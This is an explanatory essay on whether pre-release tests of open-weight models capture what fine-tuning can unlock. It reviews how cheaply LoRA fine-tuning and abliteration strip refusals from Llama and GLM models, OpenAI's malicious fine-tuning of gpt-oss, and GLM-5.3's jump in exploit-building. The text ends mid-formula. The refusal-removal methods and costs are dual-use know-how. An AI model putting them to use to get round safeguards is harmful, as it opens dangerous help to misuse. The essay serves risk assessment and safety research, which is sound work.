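# Do pre-release evaluations capture what fine-tuning can unlock in open-weight models?

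## What developers test before releasing weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 are open-weight language models. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps control of it and lets customers use it through an app or a programming interface.

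Before publishing a model's weights, many developers test what dangerous things the model can do or how well its safeguards hold. These pre-release evaluations usually test the model as released. But anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further and may end up with one that behaves quite differently, so the developer has to judge the risk of models that others could later create.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text across a huge collection of documents and picks up most of its knowledge. Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines pretrained its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 45 trillion tokens (fragments of text, images, audio and video), according to Simon Willison's blog post *Inkling* (2026). Post-training covers everything the developer does afterwards. It includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and training that makes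 the model more capable. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts coding or mathematics problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Recent gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers that year's international expert report.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or tasks. Someone who holds the weights can use it to undo the safety training (refusal removal) or to teach the model a subject in which it was weak. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, notes that the attacker chooses the data, the training objective, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of updates. The attacker's one constraint is that the model must stay fluent and useful, because without those qualities it is no use even if it answers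 every request.

Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and which OpenAI could not have withdrawn in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that no developer can make sure every copy receives a safety update. Taking down the download page still slows the spread, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes. Developers cannot rely on the filters that screen a closed model's inputs and outputs, because whoever runs the weights can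 leave them off.

### Refusal tests and capability tests

Evaluators can test whether a model complies with dangerous requests or whether it is capable of helping with them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that includes a test of each kind.

The first test used a generated set of 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another AI model judged whether each reply complied or refused. The resulting compliance rate reveals little about whether the advice would work.

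For the second, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models seldom refuse these questions because most are harmless in themselves. To get an answer even when a model would have refused, the researchers ignored its written reply and checked which of the letters A to D had the highest probability of being its first token. This method works only for multiple-choice questions, so it can't test a model on a long hacking task.

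Dombrowski and colleagues multiply the compliance rate by the accuracy to get what they call effective dangerous capability. They acknowledge that this is a rough stand-in. They would prefer to use realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they know of no such benchmark, and publishing one could be hazardous.

A model can pass a refusal test no matter how much dangerous knowledge it has. Refusals can also make a capability test unreliable. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the evaluator SaferAI could not finish a cybersecurity benchmark on the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 because of refusals, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused nothing. Scoring those refusals as wrong answers might have made Claude look less capable at hacking than GLM-5.2.

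### Why test scores are lower bounds

Write θ for the released weights and C(θ) for the released version's score on some test of dangerous capability. Let B be a budget of money, computing time, data and expertise. With that budget a person can reach some set of modified models from θ. The worst-case capability S(θ, B) is the highest score in the set:

S(θ, B) = max C(θ′), over all θ′ reachable from θ within budget B

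Leaving the weights unchanged uses none of the budget B, so the set of models reachable within that budget always includes the released model θ. The released model's capability, C(θ), is therefore at most the worst-case capability, S(θ, B), for any budget. Testing the released model gives a lower bound on the worst case but no upper bound.

Developers can fine-tune a model before release and test the result. This helps, but it gives only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can unlock. The developer's fine-tuned model, θ₁, is one more member of the set, so C(θ₁) ≤ S(θ, B) as well. Somebody else may have better data or find a better learning rate, and a clumsy run can even score below the released version. Doing ten runs instead of one can raise the lower bound but cannot establish an upper bound. Trying every combination of learning rate, step count and training algorithm would take a prohibitive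 amount of computing, as Casper and colleagues point out, and researchers do not yet know which combinations they could safely skip.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) apply the lower-bound argument to prompts too. There are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so no evaluator can search them all for the one that draws out the worst behaviour. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on the biology part of WMDP, and applied a method meant to erase that knowledge. The score fell to 24%, about what guessing would give, and a developer who stopped testing there would have reported that the model didn't know the subject. Their best prompt-based attack raised the score to 38%, and their best attack on the model's weights or internal activations raised it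 to 71%.

A high score establishes that the model has the capability, but how strongly a low score suggests its absence depends on how hard the developer tried to elicit it. S can also grow after the release, because the same sum of money buys more computing and better training recipes over time, while the developer's test report stays the same.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score on dangerous questions by removing refusals and by adding capability. Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 95% of a set of such questions and answers 60% of the rest correctly, for a score of 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%. If fine-tuning removes the refusals and accuracy holds at 60% across the whole set, the score rises to 60%. Training in the subject then raises it to 70%. Of the 67-point gap between the released model and the final one, 57 points come from removing refusals and 10 from added capability.

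That split depends on the order of the steps. If training in the subject comes first, the score rises only from 3% to 3.5%, and removing the refusals then appears to account for the other 66.5 points. Removing the refusals first is more informative, because otherwise they hide nearly all of the gain in skill. The arithmetic also assumes that the refused questions are no harder than the answered ones, which may not be true for a real model.

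In this example, a developer whose capability test bypassed refusals would have measured 60% from the start and missed only the last 10 points, while one that counted refusals as failures would have missed all 67 points. How much a developer misses therefore depends on which test it ran, and outsiders can learn that only from what the developer publishes.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about the tests they run before releasing weights. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that developers of frontier open-weight models typically tested only the safety-trained version. Meta reported assessing its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave no methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 included a short refusal test, in which the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy. As of July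 2025, DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1.

Casper and colleagues then checked developers' documentation more systematically. Among organisations that had released foundation models in 2025, they took the ten with the most downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of 15 October that year, and read the documentation for each one's most downloaded model. Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety. Only one, gpt-oss, came with a tampering evaluation, a test in which evaluators first alter the model itself. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss towards harm in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure it named malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with a published test of this kind. They add that developers may have taken safety measures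 or run tests that they did not report.

The statement about gpt-oss is now out of date. Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, and Inkling came out on 15 July (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested the results for dangerous capabilities, which makes this a second exception. The disclosure is limited because it contains no scores and appeared on 31 July, sixteen days after Inkling's weights. Willison had already remarked that Inkling's model card, the document that describes a model at release, was much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs.

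A wider review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result. It proposed four evaluation approaches suited to open-weight models and compared them with the practice of developers who released such models between January 2025 and April 2026. Of 37 model families, one met all four and most met none. Casper co-wrote both reviews, so they are not fully independent, but no published count contradicts them.

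### Recommendations to fine-tune before release

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recommended in August 2025 that developers measure worst-case capability under adversarial fine-tuning, which it called crucial for an open-weight release. It linked this testing to full-access audits, in which outside evaluators work with the weights, not just prompts. The institute's researchers ranked these audits and filtering dangerous material out of the training data as the two most important techniques available, though they presented the ranking as a best guess. They also recommended releasing in stages, so that developers can watch how people use a model before releasing its weights, which can't be reversed.

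Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) build a release procedure around the same recommendation in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise for AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They tell developers to assess the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, and consider adversarial fine-tuning a necessary part of that assessment. Before a full release, the remaining risk has to be broadly acceptable for uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned variants as well as for the released version. After a material change in the training data, post-training, architecture, tool use or mode of release, developers should run new tests of whatever the change affects. Models well below the frontier get lighter treatment on grounds of marginal risk, meaning that a release matters less if it adds little to what existing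 models make possible.

In their experiments, Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning drew more out of models than the best prompts did. A fine-tuning result can therefore serve as a cautious estimate of what prompts will achieve against the unmodified model, but it is only a lower bound on what other people's fine-tuning will achieve. Tse and colleagues overstate the finding when they cite it in their framework to support the claim that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour.

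Z.AI's practice is hard to judge from the outside. Casper and colleagues found no tampering evaluation in the documentation for its GLM-4.5 model. In 2026, the company let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, but Tse and colleagues do not state whether anyone fine-tuned the model for those evaluations.

Neither the institute nor the framework specifies a figure for the budget B, and without one a developer cannot know when it has tested enough. Tse and colleagues do describe who might spend it, in ascending order: ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. The framework measures capability against the last group. This standard is demanding but sensible, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result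 for ordinary users to download. Some useful attacks also need far fewer resources than a developer has. Casper and colleagues estimate that even where a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, running those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

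## Removing refusals by fine-tuning

Removing refusals uses very little of the budget B. Researchers showed this in October 2023, a few months after Meta released Llama 2-Chat, whose largest version was then the most capable open-weight model.

### Experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. One was the smallest Llama 2-Chat model, which has 7 billion weights, and the other was OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. Their harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

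Llama's rate of harmful responses rose from 0.3% to 50% after fine-tuning on ten examples, and to about 80% after fifty or a hundred. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another set of ten examples, which contained nothing harmful and only trained the models to be obedient, raised the rate from zero to as much as 72% for Llama and 87% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

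Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. With Alpaca, Llama's harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly had a somewhat smaller effect. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget part of its safety training while it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with it. A company that adapts a model into a chatbot for schools could therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

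In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish measured both harm and general ability, but their main results concern harm. They fine-tuned all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat on a single GPU for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples, which they kept private. On their own set of 783 harmful questions, the released 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 (95%) and the fine-tuned version refused 5 (0.6%). When they added 103 questions on copyright, which the training data did not cover, the fine-tuned version still refused only 1.9% of the total. An annotator also read all 886 replies because automatic phrase matching can miss refusals.

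The fine-tuning hardly changed general ability. The 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, an exam-style test across many academic subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, another general benchmark.

Pranav Gade and the same three researchers removed the refusals of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat in the BadLlama project. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports that this took about 18,000 question-and-answer pairs and tens of hours of training, and repeats the exercise on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. A standard method took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents for the 8-billion-weight model, and took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight one. Newer methods cut the times to one minute and 30 minutes. The smaller model's refusals could also be removed in half an hour on Google's free computing service. On HarmBench, a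 public collection of harmful requests, the modified models complied about as often as models under the best known prompt attacks, and their scores on multiple-choice exams barely fell.

### Why so little training is enough

Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of GPU memory. Volkov cites a figure of more than 780 GB for a Llama model with 65 billion weights. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which avoids most of that memory use.

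A layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W, to produce an output h = Wx. LoRA leaves W fixed and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has 8,192 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, A reduces the 8,192 input numbers to eight, and B expands those eight back to 8,192. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained values as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. Here that is 8 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 131,072, or about 0.2% of the 67.1 million values in W. B starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as its developer released it.

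Training fewer values takes less memory, because the training algorithm keeps running averages for each value it adjusts. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trained values but only a threefold saving in memory. The fixed weights still have to fit on the GPU, though storing them at lower precision reduces the space they need. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-weight model needs 70 to 80 GB at 8 bits per weight and 35 GB or more at 4 bits. The finished correction is also small. Volkov's took up less than 100 MB, and anyone with a copy of Llama 3 could add such a file to it without doing any training.

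This explains why each training step takes little compute, but not why Qi and colleagues needed only five steps to bring Llama's harmfulness rate to 50%. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers a likely reason: safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with "I cannot" is likely to continue as a refusal. If the opening agrees to help, the model tends to go on helping, because safety training did little to change what comes later. Fine-tuning therefore only has to change the opening.

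A result from Lermen and colleagues fits this account. The unmodified Llama 2-Chat models normally refused almost everything, but they refused only 35% to 55% of the time when the researchers used a simple prompt trick to steer the reply towards an agreeable opening.

The depth of safety training is a matter of degree, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe answers at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, standard training still had some effect, and the paper's method had 2.7 times as much. The deeper training made models harder to trick by supplying the opening of their answer, but this is an easier test than fine-tuning. A later section covers defences against fine-tuning.

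Removing refusals doesn't require training. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Anyone with the weights can find this direction by comparing the activations for harmful and harmless requests, then alter the weights so that the activations no longer contain it. This technique is called abliteration.

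### Modified models in circulation

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models as of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). In November, Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reported that, as of July, more than 6,500 models were tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", the last named after a free tool for removing refusals.

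*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gives a larger figure of 11,598 uncensored models. But one of the most popular, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, and Volkov names Mistral-7B as an example of a model without safety training. The count therefore seems to include models that had no refusals to remove. It also includes merged and compressed versions of other models, so the number of distinct models is probably much smaller. I trust the growth in these figures more than any one total.

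Hugging Face takes some of these models down. In early October 2026 it removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that the uploader had marketed for offensive hacking, though similar models stayed up. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that making the resulting models available to everyone is different.

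Some released versions refuse little to begin with. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused nothing in the SaferAI tests mentioned earlier, which covered hacking and dual-use biology (work that could serve either medicine or weapons). In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used a public jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits for the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, probably because those tasks had no overtly malicious framing. SaferAI's tasks may have been of the same kind, in which case the two findings agree.

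GLM-5.3 was not much more resistant. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. With the safeguards removed, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM, so independent evidence is useful. UK AISI, which tests models for the British government, similarly reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that safeguards barely hindered its evaluations of recent open-weight models.

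### Testing a version without refusals

A low rate of compliance with harmful requests before release is therefore weak evidence that a model will be safe afterwards. The rate was measured on the released version, but one user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning for a few dollars and share the modified model for others to run.

None of these experiments shows that fine-tuning adds dangerous knowledge. Ten examples can hardly teach a model how to carry out 330 different requests in 11 categories, so any skill in the replies must have come almost entirely from earlier training. A one-point rise on MMLU isn't a sign of new knowledge either.

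The experiments also don't show how good the harmful answers were. Volkov warns that the success rate counts attempts to reply, so a model that produced gibberish could still score well. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether a reply broke the usage policy, not whether its instructions would work. These experiments are therefore relevant to the 57 points from removing refusals in the previous section's worked example, but not to the 10 points from added skill.

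A developer can measure that part directly by removing the refusals itself and running its capability tests on the modified model. If removing them costs $2.50, the modified model's score is a lower bound on the worst-case capability S(θ, B) for practically any budget B. OpenAI took this step with gpt-oss before trying to raise the model's capabilities further.

CAISI left every model's built-in refusals in place for its capability tests, including GLM-5.2's, though it used versions of the closed American models with their external filters switched off. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking score. The model captured 21.4% of the available points on the exploit benchmark, and it never refused on the ten tasks where CAISI checked for refusals. A higher score would have to come from something other than abliteration, such as training in exploit development or better tools.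 In biology, CAISI measured how often the model complied and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct, so we don't know how much accurate help its refusals prevented.

Removing refusals may damage the model, in which case the modified version would score below what the original could achieve if it didn't refuse. Lermen and colleagues found no loss, and Volkov found very little. But Volkov's tests were all multiple-choice, as are MMLU and HellaSwag. A model could keep its scores on such tests and still get worse at writing long instructions or completing a fifty-step task. Volkov thought the harmful answers looked reasonably good on informal inspection and left a proper comparison for later.

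Some evidence also suggests that fine-tuning can make a model less capable. When Qi and colleagues trained for longer on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate didn't always keep rising. They suspected that the model had overfitted, or adapted too closely to its training examples, and so had become worse at answering harmful requests too. Jailbreak prompts can have a similar effect. In CAISI's tests, the best public jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to malicious cyber requests less detailed.

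If removing refusals damages the model's capabilities, the developer's test underestimates the danger. The developer should still run the test, but also check for damage. It can do this by giving the original and modified models harmless tasks similar to those in the test, such as ordinary programming if the test covers exploit development. If the modified model does worse on the harmless tasks, the developer should try another removal method. Either way, it should report the best score from several methods.

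It should also check that the refusals are gone. The maker of one abliterated version of GLM-5.3 claims that the model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Refusals at that rate would matter little, lowering the hypothetical model's score in the worked example from 60% to 55.5%.

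## Testing how far fine-tuning can raise dangerous capabilities

Removing refusals brings out skills that a model already has. To learn how much skill further training could add, a developer has to train its own model on harmful tasks, as an attacker would. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and published the study in August 2025.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI assumed a technically skilled attacker who can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can collect training data on a harmful subject, run reinforcement learning at scale and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on GPU time. That sum gives a rough value for the budget B, which the guidance for developers doesn't specify.

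The researchers trained a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, with the same software used to train OpenAI's own reasoning models. They first used a short round of reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a graduate-level science test. They reported this version's results separately so that readers can see how much of any later gain came from ending refusals.

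For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it questions from public and internal collections. Early experiments had shown that it lagged furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

The largest change came on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored 0 because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. On debugging protocols, the fine-tuned model still fell short of experts despite the extra data. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to the browsing tool, so the biology training itself probably added little.

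Fine-tuning raised scores less in cybersecurity. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to recover a hidden string, and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. The score on that set rose slightly, but the increase was within the error bars. They also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps together. Every model they tried scored 0% on the ranges unless it received hints.

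None of the other methods OpenAI tried, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model, added more than four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code on their own machine, but they would be hard to hide on a live network.

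Most of the failures behind the weak hacking scores came from poor general habits: the model misjudged time limits, handled tools clumsily or abandoned promising approaches. Refusals don't explain the scores, because the released gpt-oss never refused in these tests. OpenAI wasn't surprised that training on hacking puzzles did little to fix the poor habits, since gpt-oss had already had extensive general training as an agent. But if general weaknesses were holding the model back, better general training could raise its hacking ability more than the puzzles did, a possibility the study didn't test.

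The paper lists other gaps. The training data included no real-world zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker), the tools were basic, and further pretraining on biology might have raised capabilities further than reinforcement learning could.

### What OpenAI compared the results with

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two performed about equally on average. In cybersecurity, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss.

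OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, often by a small margin. In the SecureBio tests, it led DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points, even when R1 could browse the web. But OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other models, and it acknowledges that this underestimates their worst-case capabilities.

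OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available without advancing the frontier much. This was one of its reasons for publishing the weights.

### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before OpenAI ran the final experiments. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account of the review. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days.

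METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and several improved the study. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA, the protocol-debugging test, that had overestimated performance. It also added the training data with planted errors. OpenAI reports in its model card that it adopted nine recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The ninth may be an urgent item that METR considered only partly addressed, though METR doesn't explain the difference.

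That item was a request for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. The omission is serious because o3 was already close to the threshold. METR notes that o3 had passed the expert baseline on all but one of the four biology tests OpenAI had been using, the exception being ProtocolQA. A model that performs about as well as o3 may therefore be just below the threshold, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how far below.

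METR also wasn't asked whether gpt-oss would be dangerous in the hands of someone with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

### The Inkling tests

Thinking Machines describes its fine-tuning of Inkling and Inkling-Small as a study "to elicit worst-case capabilities". It trained these variants to comply with harmful requests, which was the first step in OpenAI's study. But it describes no equivalent of OpenAI's second step, which was training to make the model better at biology or hacking.

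According to the company, the variants gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks, and they remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous capabilities in the same fields. The four organisations found no capabilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow.

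Along with the scores, Thinking Machines left out the variants' training budget, their training data, and the names of the models it compared them with. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether Inkling had little dangerous skill for refusals to hide or whether the fine-tuning was too weak to bring it out. The test is still better than none, and its result is plausible for a model that the company itself places behind the frontier, but it gives a weaker lower bound on the worst case than OpenAI's test does.

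### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

A much larger rise in capability came from a developer that was simply improving its product. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, on the same base model as before. These are some of the scores it gives:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
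| CyberGym | Finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | Exploitation tasks solved, of 869 | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | Exploitation tasks solved, of 869 | 39 | 130 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | General work at the command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |

The ExploitBench score more than doubled, and the share of ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours rose from 4.5% to 15%. Removing refusals can't explain the ExploitBench gain, since GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten tasks where CAISI checked. That gain almost certainly reflects greater skill, which OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning hardly improved in cybersecurity.

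Z.ai's card calls the new hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected as post-training grew. But Z.ai also deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both accounts could be true if practice at finding flaws, together with a lot of general training, also made the model better at exploiting them. The model's general skill did rise. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second and GLM-5.2 fifth on FrontierSWE, an outside test on difficult software projects.

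This fits OpenAI's diagnosis that general weaknesses held gpt-oss back more than a lack of hacking knowledge did. It doesn't show that OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss was poor, because GLM-5.2 was a newer model that may have had more room to improve, and reinforcement learning had another year to advance.

### Outside tests before and after

Z.ai's figures need outside support, partly because its notes on ExploitGym describe how it tested GLM-5.3 and two rivals but not GLM-5.2. CAISI's July assessment is a good check on GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score. It measured 21.4%, close to Z.ai's 24.4, even though the two used different software to run the tests. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking but still well behind the strongest closed American models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench.

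By September the assessments were quite different. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the two models had similar results. This agrees with the numbers above, where Z.ai's 54.4 for GLM-5.3 is just under CAISI's 57.2 for Mythos Preview, though the comparison is loose because the set-ups differed. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, as rating GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

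Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers broadly agree with its findings. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, it completed three at least once and never completed the other ten. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result from an openly available model.

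CAISI's July report described GLM-5.2 accurately, but within weeks it was a poor guide to what the same base model could do after more training.

### How much the GLM case proves

Z.ai did this work itself, with its own data, training environments and computing power. The card doesn't give the cost, so outsiders can't tell whether it was within the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's imagined attacker. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, so it has far more resources than most people who download a model and is closer to the start-up in METR's example. A criminal group that downloaded GLM-5.2 in June could probably not have produced GLM-5.3 by August.

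It is also uncertain which model Z.ai started training from. Constellation Research describes GLM-5.3 as post-trained on GLM-5.2, which would mean that Z.ai continued from the model it had already published. Z.ai's model card states only that the two share a base model, which usually means a model that has been pretrained but not post-trained. Z.ai may therefore have gone back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and redone the post-training with a better method. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributes the gains to more reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments, which is consistent with either explanation.

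The difference matters for the formula in the first section. If training began from the published GLM-5.2 weights, then GLM-5.3 is one of the models that someone could produce from them, and the worst-case capability S(GLM-5.2, B) was at least 54.4 on ExploitBench for an actor with Z.ai's resources. If training began from an unpublished checkpoint, the case doesn't prove that an outsider could have got as far from the published weights, though they might well have, because those weights contain the same pretraining.

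The case also doesn't show a pre-release evaluation failing. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July, three weeks after GLM-5.2 came out, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), published it on 17 July. Z.ai had reported no hacking scores for the model. Government testers can work faster when a developer offers a model through its own service before publishing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' tests of a model that Moonshot AI had launched on 16 July and planned to publish as open weights by 27 July.

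Subject to those reservations, testing GLM-5.2 only as released would have missed a 30-point rise on ExploitBench. Removing refusals would not have revealed it, and light training on hacking puzzles might not have either.

### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied heavily on marginal risk when they decided to release their models. The reasoning is that if an attacker can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another protects nobody and deprives researchers and defenders of something useful.

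In the notation used earlier, let A be the set of open-weight models already available. The marginal capability M of releasing a model θ is:

M(θ) = S(θ, B) − max S(φ, B), over all φ in A

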